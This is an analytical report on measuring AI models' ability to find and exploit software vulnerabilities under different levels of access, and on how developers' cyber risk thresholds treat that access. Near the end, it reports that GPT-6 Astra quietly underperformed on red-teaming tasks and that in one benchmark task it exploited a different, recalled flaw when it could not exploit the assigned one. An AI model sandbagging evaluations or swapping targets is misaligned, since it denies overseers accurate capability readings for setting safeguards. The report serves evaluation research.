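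SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that early results came from work on 19 of these projects and from OpenAI's wider searches. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old memory flaw in OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old one. OpenAI's researchers also reported five exploitable bugs in V8 and more than ten in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser.

On dnsmasq, a small network program, OpenAI's Codex flagged code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that later received public identifiers. This is a rare estimate of recall on real software, but it is based on only six flaws.

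Another result suggests that human experts were finding the same bugs. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. Five of the six contestants who had registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. If they withdrew because of the patch, several of them had probably found the flaw independently, but SiliconANGLE doesn't report their reasons.

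### GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox and Linux

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as one that finds and confirms exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than previously thought. According to Digital Watch, Mozilla fixed somewhat more than 70 high-severity flaws in all of 2025, fewer than this one search found. The model supplied evidence, repeatable tests and proposed fixes. Firefox's public source code was available throughout.

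The Linux search is better documented. OpenAI's researchers built an automated system that looks for flaws, tests them and writes patches. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), AI agents first selected the most promising 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel's code. Agents then read this code for possible flaws and tested them in isolated virtual machines, so they had access to both the source code and private running copies of the kernel.

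The system confirmed 1,724 flaws. For 948 of them (55%), it produced a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenNET reports that 291 flaws yielded exploits that leak information. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single run validated the 948 flaws and generated patches for them for $1.2 million. That is about $1,280 per exploitable flaw, or $700 per confirmed flaw.

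Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the 1,724 flaws were already under public discussion, so not all of them were zero-days. Rediscovering those flaws is still evidence of skill if the agents couldn't see the discussions, but if they could, some of the successes began with a hint.

The severity of the flaws also depends on the test machine. The 948 exploits worked on typical versions of Linux with standard defences enabled. OpenNET reports that in the more restricted setup of kernelCTF, a Google contest for attacks on the kernel, only 21 exploits gained full control and 25 leaked information. Even so, human contestants had demonstrated only 26 full-control exploits there in 2026. The system found 1,724 Linux flaws in total, but the owner of a hardened server might care more about the 21 full-control exploits.

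Accounts differ on which model did the work. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Bot Mutiny and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) credit GPT-6 Cyber. Several models may have handled different stages. With the same target and scaffold, GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 exploits and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166. That gap is better evidence of improvement than either total alone, but it reflects exploitation as well as discovery, so it doesn't show how many more flaws the newer model could find.

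OpenAI also tested the model with less access. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model exploited 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in a test of web applications without source code, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the 40.3% with the 55% from Linux wouldn't show how much source code helps, because the Linux figure counts only flaws that the system had already found and confirmed.

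### Forescout on open-source and compiled software

Forescout, which sells security products for connected devices, has tested what attackers could do with models that anyone can use. In an earlier study in 2026, it gave eight models the source code of OpenNDS, a program that shows the login page on public Wi-Fi networks. The researchers chose an old version with flaws they knew about and removed some of the easier ones. Each model had five tries at finding a flaw that would let an attacker run commands remotely.

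Five of the 40 tries succeeded, three by Claude Opus 4.6 and one each by Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. The other five models never succeeded. In one successful run, Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's experts had missed. In the other four, the models rediscovered a flaw that had been public since 2023. They described it as the public record did, although Forescout's analysis had placed the error in a different area of memory. The researchers suggest the public description may explain the mismatch, in which case the models were partly recalling it.

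Forescout then ran RAPTOR, a scaffold that combines AI agents with conventional code scanners, on the latest version. It raised 72 alerts and dismissed 66 of them itself. Another agent tested the remaining six against a running copy and ruled out four, leaving two new vulnerabilities. RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a simple instruction. Its scanners couldn't follow data between two programming languages, so the model never had a chance to examine that flaw.

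The larger study, in November, covered both open-source code and compiled software without source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left*, reports that the study examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let industrial equipment, medical devices and other products communicate over networks. Some of the affected devices have been discontinued, and no vendor remains to patch them.

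Conventional scanners first flagged suspicious code, using 32 rules the researchers had developed from their earlier investigations. Agents built on Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach the code, and finally tried to run the software and trigger the problem. The researchers could guide this last stage.

The system produced 312 distinct candidates, and testing and review confirmed 99 (32%) of them. Sixty-six were new, and about half of those were of high or critical severity. The models cost $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $18 to $35 for each new flaw. The full cost was much higher, because these figures exclude about 80 hours of validation and the work of building the system.

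The agents had source code for the open-source stacks but only compiled software for the others. The total of 99 confirmed flaws covers both groups, so it can't show how much the missing source code mattered. The work on both groups also used human knowledge of similar flaws, through the 32 rules, and the researchers had already studied seven of the ten stacks.

Forescout compared the 90 hours of analysis and validation with about nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria, its investigation of such software in 2020 and 2021. That manual work had helped to produce the rules, so the comparison favours the AI system. It still shows how quickly a group with the right experience can repeat an old search with new tools.

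### Why counts are weak measures of ability

Epoch AI tracked high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and by 262% in May. Either a better model or the $100 million that Anthropic offered for searching would produce such a rise. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase vulnerabilities. Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program, but the result suggests that more spending on older models could have uncovered some of the same bugs.

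The pass@k formula can help to separate spending from ability. Applied to a program with N flaws, it gives the expected number of different flaws found in n runs:

F = N × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each run has a 1% chance of finding each one. Ten runs find about 10 flaws, and 100 runs find about 63. If the developers fix those 63 and an equally good model makes another 100 runs, it finds only about 23. The model's ability is the same in all three cases. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so later searches would usually find even fewer, because the easy ones tend to be found first.

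Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview later found 271, and GPT-6 Cyber then found 81. These counts don't rank the models, because the budgets differed, the 81 includes only high-severity flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of bugs before GPT-6 Cyber's search.

The Linux kernel shows the same problem with public records. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), describes figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. Developers fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release in versions 6.9 to 6.19, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Kroah-Hartman confirmed that the figures count flaws fixed, not introduced, and hinted that better search tools were behind the rise, so the rise doesn't mean that Linux had become less secure. The maintainers were "completely overwhelmed" by then,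 according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

Public records can also undercount vulnerabilities. In an article on Project Memoria, SecurityWeek reports that some developers of TCP/IP stacks fixed vulnerabilities without giving them public identifiers. A count like Epoch AI's would not include these.

OpenAI's agents picked the 7% of the kernel that looked most promising, so one cannot multiply 1,724 by 14 to estimate the flaws in the rest. Companies also prefer to announce searches that went well. The curl result is public because an independent maintainer described it, and a company whose private audit found nothing has little reason to do the same. Later accounts of even careful studies can omit their failures. SecurityWeek lists 15 stacks in Project Memoria, including one in which the researchers found no vulnerabilities. Pogorelec counts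 14, possibly leaving that one out.

The largest problem with using a vendor's search to judge threats is that it shows what a model can do with the vendor's access. If the company that wrote the hotel's guest book finds 50 flaws in its private source code, a criminal with the same model won't necessarily find 50, because the criminal may have only a binary or the hotel's web address. Attackers can also read the source code of open-source targets such as Firefox and Linux, so one with the same model and budget could run much the same search.

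| Programme | Access | Targets | Reported results | What the headline figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Grand Challenge, qualifying round (2015) | Binaries only | 131 small programs written for the contest | Trail of Bits' machine found flaws in 65 and repaired 94 | Performance on ordinary commercial software |
| AI Cyber Challenge, final (2025) | Source code and running copies, sometimes with a recent change as a hint | Open-source projects with planted flaws | 54 of 63 or 70 planted flaws found and 43 patched; 18 real flaws found | Real flaws that the machines missed |
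| Big Sleep | Source code and a debugger, sometimes with outside clues | Open-source software such as SQLite and FFmpeg | 20 flaws in the first public list | Programs searched, failed runs and cost |
| Project Glasswing | Mostly the source code of partners' own software | Firefox, curl, Cloudflare's repositories and others | 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150; 1 of 5 reports on curl confirmed | Spending by each partner, and searches that found little |
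| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | Public source code | Firefox | 81 new high-severity flaws; 30 known flaws upgraded | Failed runs, rejected reports and cost |
| OpenAI's Linux search | Source code and private running copies | 2.8 million lines of the kernel | 1,724 flaws confirmed; full-control exploits for 948 | Flaws missed in those lines, and how the other 93% of the code compares |
| Forescout (November 2026) | Source code for some targets, compiled software for others | 10 TCP/IP stacks | 99 of 312 candidates confirmed; 66 new | Results for each access level separately |

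## Whether the three access levels are separate capability tiers

Calling the three access levels capability tiers implies that they run in order from easier to harder, and that a model can pass one level and fail the next. An evaluator who doesn't assume this could still report the model's access with every score and treat vulnerability discovery as one ability.

The argument for tiers has four premises:

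1. Models succeed at different rates on the same targets when only their access changes.
2. The difference doesn't come just from tools, budgets or hints.
3. The difference lasts as models improve.
4. Separate grades lead people to make different decisions.

A difference between access levels that disappears with a larger budget or a newer model would justify better test conditions, not separate grades. Separate grades would also be unnecessary if they led to the same decisions as a single score.

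Some researchers treat the levels as distinct. *Enhancing Reverse Engineering* (2024) describes vulnerability analysis of source code and of binaries as separate areas of research. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call binary-only work "a distinct capability rather than a harder variant of source-code analysis". But their benchmark has no version with source code, so their results don't test this claim.

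### The same targets with and without source code

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the first premise. David and Gervais wrote 20 small programs that answer requests over a network, each with one vulnerability. The agent could contact the program in all 600 runs but could read its source code in only half of them. The tools, budget and scoring stayed the same.

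| Targets | Runs that demonstrated the flaw, with source | Runs that demonstrated the flaw, without source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 web services in Python | 88.0% | 60.7% |
| 10 compiled C programs | 46.0% | 4.7% |
| All 20 | 67.0% | 32.7% |

Agents without the source code never received the compiled files, so the experiment compares source access with remote probing for both rows of targets and doesn't cover binary-only reverse engineering.

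The programs are also tiny, at 15 to 44 lines each, so an agent with the source code can read everything at once. An auditor of a large program must first find the right place to look. The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, are now old. The result shows that access can make a large difference, but the same gap may not appear with current models and real software.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 13 real Android apps. Every agent received the app's installation file, with its internal names scrambled, and could run the app and contact its server. In half the tests, the agent also received the source code. Hidden checks then tested for signs that the agent's attack had broken one of the app's security rules, such as a rule that other apps can't change the phone's recorded location.

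Source code helped much less here. Five agents broke a rule in 41 of 125 combinations of agent, app and attack setting with the source code (32.8%), and in 36 of 125 without it (28.8%). That difference could be chance. But the agents found more distinct vulnerabilities with the source code (17) than without it (12). Of the 19 vulnerabilities found in total, seven turned up only with source code and two only without it.

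Refusals may have hidden part of the benefit of source code. The two Claude agents did equally well with and without it, but Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%. Android apps usually keep more of their structure after compilation than C programs do, so source code could make a bigger difference for a stripped C binary.

The attacker's position made a bigger difference than the source code. Without source code, the agents succeeded in 26 of 65 combinations (40%) when they could install a malicious app on the victim's phone, and in 10 of 60 (17%) when they had only an ordinary account on the app's server. These two positions expose different flaws, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, but it suggests that the attacker's position is an important factor that "with or without source" leaves out.

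Companies that sell AI penetration tests report very different gains from giving the system source code. Escape ran its system on two open-source web applications, Photoview and Fider, with and without their code. With the code, confirmed findings rose from 12 to 28 on Photoview but only from 26 to 28 on Fider. The extra findings were mostly medium or low severity, and the system found no high-severity flaw with the code that it had missed without it.

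Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* reports a much larger effect from more than 1,000 tests by another company, Aikido. Tests with source code found seven times as many high and critical vulnerabilities as tests without it, and needed 15 agent launches per finding instead of 31. These figures call for caution because Aikido, whose product reads customers' code, benefits if customers believe code access matters. Customers who share their code may also have larger applications or give testers more accounts, which would raise the number of findings regardless of code access.

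Aikido also sponsored a comparison by the security firm Doyensec, again on Fider and Photoview. Aikido's product had the source code and found 49 confirmed vulnerabilities, while a rival product from XBOW found 31 without it. The products differ in much more than access, so this gap is weak evidence about the value of source code. Only three vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so each product missed many flaws that the other found.

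The first premise therefore holds, in the sense that source code helped overall in every study that kept the targets the same, by 4 to 34 percentage points. None of these studies compared all three access levels.

### Why Shannon's 96% and XBOW's 85% don't compare

XBOW also publishes a well-known benchmark. According to *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), it has 104 web application challenges, each with a hidden flag. Shannon, an AI penetration testing tool, solved 100 of them (96%) with source code. Leading AI agents and expert human testers had earlier solved about 85% without source code. One could take the 11-point gap as the value of source code.

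But Shannon ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the earlier results came from other systems and from people. The tools and budgets differed too. *Baselines Before Architecture* warns that studies of AI penetration testing often change the model, tools, choice of tasks and budget together, so nobody can tell which change produced a better score.

The tasks weren't identical either. Shannon's developers removed clues from the source code, including variable names such as "isVulnerable" and comments explaining the flaw. They warn that the two results aren't directly comparable. A fair test would run Shannon on the same cleaned challenges without the source code. Even that test might understate how much the code helps, because Shannon fails only four challenges with it and so is already close to the maximum score.

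In each of the four failures, Shannon located at least part of the vulnerability but misjudged it or couldn't complete a demonstration. Reading the code had brought it close to success, and the remaining difficulty was in dealing with the running application.

### XBOW's test without a live site

XBOW sells automated penetration tests of running websites, and Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports how the model did on XBOW's internal benchmark of open-source web applications, kept at old versions with known flaws. The system passes a case only if it demonstrates the flaw within 80 actions, such as running a script.

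Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. Ziegler concluded that the model was good at writing code and even better at reading it. It was also expensive, and at equal running cost it was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks.

XBOW then tested Mythos Preview with part of its access removed. The best results came from having both the live site and the source code. Removing the live site hurt results more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. Other models' results fell even more without the live site.

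XBOW found that a model did better with the site alone than with the code alone, which counts against ranking the access levels on a single scale of difficulty. If source-available auditing were the easiest level and remote probing the hardest, the model should have done better with the code. The code shows how the program handles its input and the site shows how an installed copy responds, so each provides information the other lacks. Which one a model needs more depends on the task and the model.

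A supporter of tiers could reply that source-available auditing usually includes a running copy of the target. XBOW's result would then fit the order of the tiers, because access to code and a site beat access to a site alone. But this definition would exclude some real searches, such as the one in which Anthropic's model found the EDK II flaw by reading code without running it. It would also attribute to source code some of what the running copy contributes.

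The scoring rule also matters. XBOW counts only demonstrated flaws, so a model that identifies the right line but can't test an attack gets no credit. David and Gervais recorded this kind of failure separately. In 49 runs, all on compiled programs with source code provided, the agent named the right type of flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. If XBOW had scored written reports of flaws, source code might have mattered more than access to the site.

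XBOW also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells access to live sites in a form that AI models can use, and Ziegler calls this its "value proposition". CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes a later XBOW report that reached the same conclusion about other models, but this isn't independent confirmation. Aikido, which sells tests that use source code, stresses the benefits of source code. To confirm the result, an evaluator with nothing to sell would need to repeat XBOW's test on public tasks.

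### Budget, tools and hints

Changes in effort and information can move a score as much as source code does, even when access to the code stays the same. In *CyberBinGym*, agents receive stripped binaries of a program from before and after a security fix. They have to produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version, and then exploit it. GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the 100 flaws and exploited 20. Wijayadi and colleagues then varied the conditions on sets of 20 tasks:

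| What changed | Flaws triggered in the weaker condition | Flaws triggered in the stronger condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent had the fixed binary | 11 of 20 without it | 18 of 20 with it |
| Reasoning effort | 6 of 20 with none | 18 of 20 at the maximum |
| Number of attempts | 68% with one | 90% within three |

The fixed binary gives the model a hint, while the other two rows concern effort. Better tools can matter too. Lee and colleagues found that SLYP located more flaws in Windows binaries than general-purpose agents did. A model could fail a binary-only test at low effort and pass it at high effort, so a tier would mean little unless the evaluator stated how much effort the model was allowed.

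These results suggest an objection to the second premise. Source code may only save work, and a model without it might get the same result by making more attempts.

David and Gervais' data allow a rough check. A single agent without source code demonstrated the flaw in 33% of runs. If all the targets were equally hard, the pass@k formula would give three such agents a combined success rate of

1 − (1 − 0.33)^3 ≈ 70%

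That would match the 68% a single agent reached with source code, but in practice a system of three independent agents reached only 53%. The extra attempts recovered more than half of the loss.

Much of the shortfall comes from targets that agents never solved without source code. On three of the compiled programs, agents succeeded in 67% to 100% of runs with the code and in none of 15 runs without it. Repeated attempts within the tested budgets therefore did not make up for the missing code. However, 15 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, so agents might have solved these targets with a much larger budget.

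Source code can also contain hints that a real program wouldn't, such as names like "isVulnerable" that show the model where to look. A benchmark that leaves them in will overstate how much access to the source helps.

Hints don't always help. When Wijayadi and colleagues added a description of the vulnerability to 50 tasks, Kimi K3 triggered 35 flaws, up from 32, but GPT-5.6 triggered 43, down from 45. Both agents already had the fixed binary, so the description may have added little that they couldn't find out themselves.

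The second premise holds in a weaker form. Access has its own effect, but it can be smaller than the effect of reasoning effort, and part of it disappears with more attempts.

### Better models without source code

Recent results challenge the third premise most. In April 2026, Ziegler reported in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws in XBOW's benchmark, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 also did better without source code than GPT-5 did with it, so its greater ability more than made up for the loss of access.

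Binaries have also become less of an obstacle. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), agents given a binary, a disassembler and a debugger, but no source code or hint about where to look, found bugs in all twelve targets. The 204 searches averaged about 20 hours and about $260 each. GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench and in the Zero Energy range also support this.

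A tier remains meaningful after a model passes it. The AI Security Institute still distinguishes apprentice tasks from expert tasks, although models have moved up through both. The premise requires only that source code continues to make a difference for newer models, and so far it does. With source code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler declared XBOW's benchmark for that setting dead. CyberScoop compared GPT-5.5 without the code to GPT-5 with it, though its account could be read as saying that GPT-5.5 itself did better without the code.

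Whether the gap between results with and without source code is narrowing or widening depends on how one measures it. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus 4.6 misses 20 of 100 flaws without source code and 10 with it. After the reductions that XBOW reported, Mythos Preview would miss about 12 without source code and between 4 and 5 with it. The difference would fall from 10 flaws to about 7, but the share of misses that source code prevents would rise from half to about 60%.

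Current methods for turning binaries back into source code still lose information, so they may not close the gap between the two. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, the best model for cleaning up decompiled code raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. For up to a tenth of the known vulnerabilities, the recovered code no longer reproduced the crash.

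Older analysis tools had similar trouble. Penligent's *Anthropic Mythos, Strong Claims and Thin Binary Proof*, an article by a security vendor, cites a 2022 study in which tools found the same vulnerabilities in decompiled code as in source code in 71% of cases, but with many more false reports. An AI agent can avoid some of these errors by checking its findings against the original binary, as Mythos Preview did.

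The gap may last longest among weaker models. In *MobileCybench*, source code raised the success rate of GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five agents, from 16% to 24%, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 36% to 40%. Each agent had only 25 combinations at each access level, so the two gains differ by only one success. The two models differ more clearly on SRE-Bench, where GLM-5.2 solved no binaries and GPT-5.6 Sol solved many.

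The evidence supports a lasting advantage from having source code, but the best models now succeed at all three access levels, so the levels don't appear to be lasting barriers.

### Decisions that depend on access

Separate scores already help people choose a model for security work, since a single combined score could lead them to pick the wrong one for the job. XBOW's results favour Mythos Preview for auditing source code. For tests of live sites, Ziegler often prefers to give GPT-5.5 more time, because Mythos Preview costs much more to run.

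If a company is deciding whether to show its code to an outside tester and cares only about severe flaws, Escape's figures suggest it could keep the code private, but Aikido's suggest it would then miss most of those flaws. Better measurements with and without source code could settle the question. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators should report more than a success rate, including which flaws an agent finds, in which applications, and with what access and attack setting.

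All of these decisions require measuring each access level separately, but not ranking the levels. For example, a buyer can compare two models on live sites without deciding whether live sites are a higher tier than binaries.

Rules that trigger safeguards are a better argument for tiers because they need a threshold, but an evaluator can set a separate threshold for each score. For example, a rule could apply to any model that finds a given share of the flaws in a remote test, however well it does with source code. The fourth premise therefore supports measuring by access, but doesn't settle whether the access levels are ordered tiers.

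### How Common Criteria scores knowledge of a target

Product certifiers have long had to decide how much weight to give an attacker's knowledge. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, and its manual for evaluators is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The scheme uses a calculation called attack potential to estimate how much an attacker would need to succeed.

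GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from a standards body for secure devices, describes a method in which an evaluator gives an attack points for five factors and adds them up. A higher total means a more demanding attack. An attack can earn up to 19 points for time, 11 for knowledge of the target, 10 for the window of opportunity (how much access to the product the attack needs), and 8 for expertise. The fifth factor is equipment.

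Suppose the company that wrote the hotel's guest book sells it only as a binary and closely guards the source code. A team of experts could obtain the source code and find the flaw almost at once, or study the binary for as long as the scale allows. The team would need the same equipment either way, and it could practise on its own copy.

| Factor | Route through the secret source code | Route through the binary |
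|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 19 |
| Expertise | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Total, before equipment | 19 | 27 |

Using the secret code adds 11 points for knowledge but removes 19 others, so the first route is less demanding by 8 points. If the company published its code, the first route would lose those 11 points and score only 8.

The calculation treats what the attacker knows as one factor among several, not as a separate tier, and more time or skill can make up for less knowledge. Common Criteria applies its grades to the total. In the version that GlobalPlatform describes for smartcards and similar devices, totals of 16 to 20 count as "Basic", 21 to 24 as "Enhanced-Basic" and 25 to 30 as "Moderate". That version has its own point tables, so these bands don't apply to the totals in the example.

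In the smartcard version, the evaluator also scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, then adds the two scores because a complete attack needs both (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). This resembles the distinction between access at discovery and access at attack.

Evaluators can't simply adopt the points, because attack potential rates an attack on a product and a capability evaluation rates a model. The scale for time also assumes human attackers. An AI developer can run a thousand searches at once, so it can finish months of work much sooner by spending more money. Still, the scheme shows that an evaluator can account for access without making each level a separate grade.

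### Tiers, one difficulty scale or a profile

Evaluators can report results at different access levels in at least three ways. They can rank the levels as tiers, treat access as a difficulty setting for one ability, or publish a profile of separate, unranked scores.

Tiers are the easiest to communicate. A reader who learns that a model has passed "binary-only" would assume that it can also find flaws with source code, which is usually true for the same flaws. In David and Gervais' experiment, no target had a higher success rate without source code than with it. The order is reliable there because the model with source code also had everything available in the other condition. XBOW compared code alone with a site alone, so neither condition included the other, and the expected order did not hold.

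A tier can also be misleading when the tests at each level use different targets. For example, a model might pass a binary-only test on small programs but fail a source-code test on the Linux kernel.

The idea of one ability with a difficulty setting is more flexible. A simple version, common in educational testing, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d − c

Here p is the chance of success, a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the flaw, and c is a fixed penalty for reduced access, which is zero with full access. If this formula fitted the results, an evaluator could test a model with source code, subtract the penalty, and predict how it would do with only outside access.

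A fixed penalty for losing access fits the available data poorly. David and Gervais' agents solved nine of the 20 targets in every run with source code. Without it, their success on those nine ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of this spread could reflect differences in difficulty that don't show up when every run succeeds. But losing the source code also seems to hurt much more for some kinds of flaw than for others, which a fixed penalty can't represent. XBOW reports that other models lost more than Mythos Preview without a live site, which suggests that the penalty also depends on the model.

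A more complicated formula could include a separate penalty for each type of flaw and each model. But the evaluator would then have to measure all those penalties, so the formula would save little work compared with publishing the scores.

A profile fits the evidence best. With it, an evaluator can show that a model is strong with source code and weak from outside, or the reverse, without deciding which matters more. The evaluator can also record what the model can read separately from what it can run or contact. XBOW's three conditions would then be three unranked entries in a grid. Where one entry includes all the access of another, the evaluator can still check that the extra access doesn't lower the score.

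Testing a model at all three access levels takes more time and money than testing it at one, and readers of the resulting profile may look only at the highest score. An evaluator can save effort by using the same vulnerable programs at every level, compiled for the binary tests and installed on a server for the remote ones. Each attempt must start fresh so that the model can't carry over what it learned from the source code.

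A model can score low because it withholds effort, not only because it refuses. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on tasks such as red-teaming.

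## What access means for risk thresholds and threat forecasts

AI developers use vulnerability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and security planners use them to estimate which systems attackers will soon be able to break into. Access affects both judgments because a model that finds flaws only with source code is a greater danger to a browser whose code is public than to a bank website whose code is private.

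### Cyber thresholds at three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a policy that lists the abilities at which a model would need extra protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model can reach High by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It reaches Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

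These definitions cover how well defended the target is and how much a person may help, but not whether the model has source code, a binary or only a network connection. Read strictly, the phrase about being given only a goal would rule out providing the target's source code, but OpenAI may mean only that nobody gives the model a plan. The part about zero-day exploits doesn't limit what the model can read, so a success with source code counts.

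In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High models as ones that can, among other things, develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". "Remote" describes the attack, as it does in a security advisory, not what the model could read while searching for vulnerabilities.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical ratings in November. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI still uses the older framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

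Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of the four covers finding software vulnerabilities. The threshold for misaligned systems applies to those that "have extensive access to sensitive assets". Here, access refers to what a company lets its own AI system use, but the example shows that a threshold can combine an ability with the conditions that make it dangerous.

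Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic's own safeguards already distinguish between access levels to some extent, because they let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but block certain other security tasks.

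Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines cyber risk as the risk of "models assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". This definition doesn't specify how much access the model has to the target, so it applies at every access level. The April 2026 version added a lower set of warning levels for some other risks, but not for cyber. Google's evaluators aim to give a model the scaffold and computing power that the threat would probably involve. They could specify access in the same way, by stating what the attacker in each scenario can read.

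There is a reasonable case for leaving access out of a threshold, because safeguards are meant to prevent harm and attackers will use whatever access is available. A rule that covered only binaries could miss a model that is dangerous mainly because it reads open-source code well. But the evidence that a model has passed a threshold depends on the access it had during testing. Two evaluators could test the same model on the same browser, one with the source code and one with only the installed program, and reach different ratings under the same definition.

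### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the November system card, quotes OpenAI's decision to rate both of those models Critical as well.

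Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because of the rating, the company paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

OpenAI described the rating as meaning that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The announcement didn't define that access, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives details for most of the tests:

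| Test | What GPT-6 Astra could read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Source code, binaries, a bug description and the patch | Full score |
| Sandbox Bench, an internal test | Source code | Exploited 10 of 22 targets; GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 1 |
| SRE-Bench | Binaries without source code | Solved 99.2% within four attempts |
| Hardened browser | Source code and compiled builds | Took control of the computer running the official release |
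| Hardened operating-system kernel | Source code and compiled builds | Gained full control from an ordinary user account |

The browser and kernel tests are the most relevant to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, compiled builds, debuggers, disassemblers and web access. The model could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

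Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack, and it broke into the public release after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the latest source code and turned one into a working attack within 12 hours.

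Both tests therefore began with source-available auditing. If the products are open source, real attackers have the same code, so the tests are realistic in this respect. OpenAI hasn't named the products, but the flaws were reported to their "maintainers", which suggests they are open source. If the products are closed source, the tests would show what the vendor, or someone with leaked code, could find.

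OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench result. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different public flaw and exploited that. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark with 20 V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again produced many more working exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

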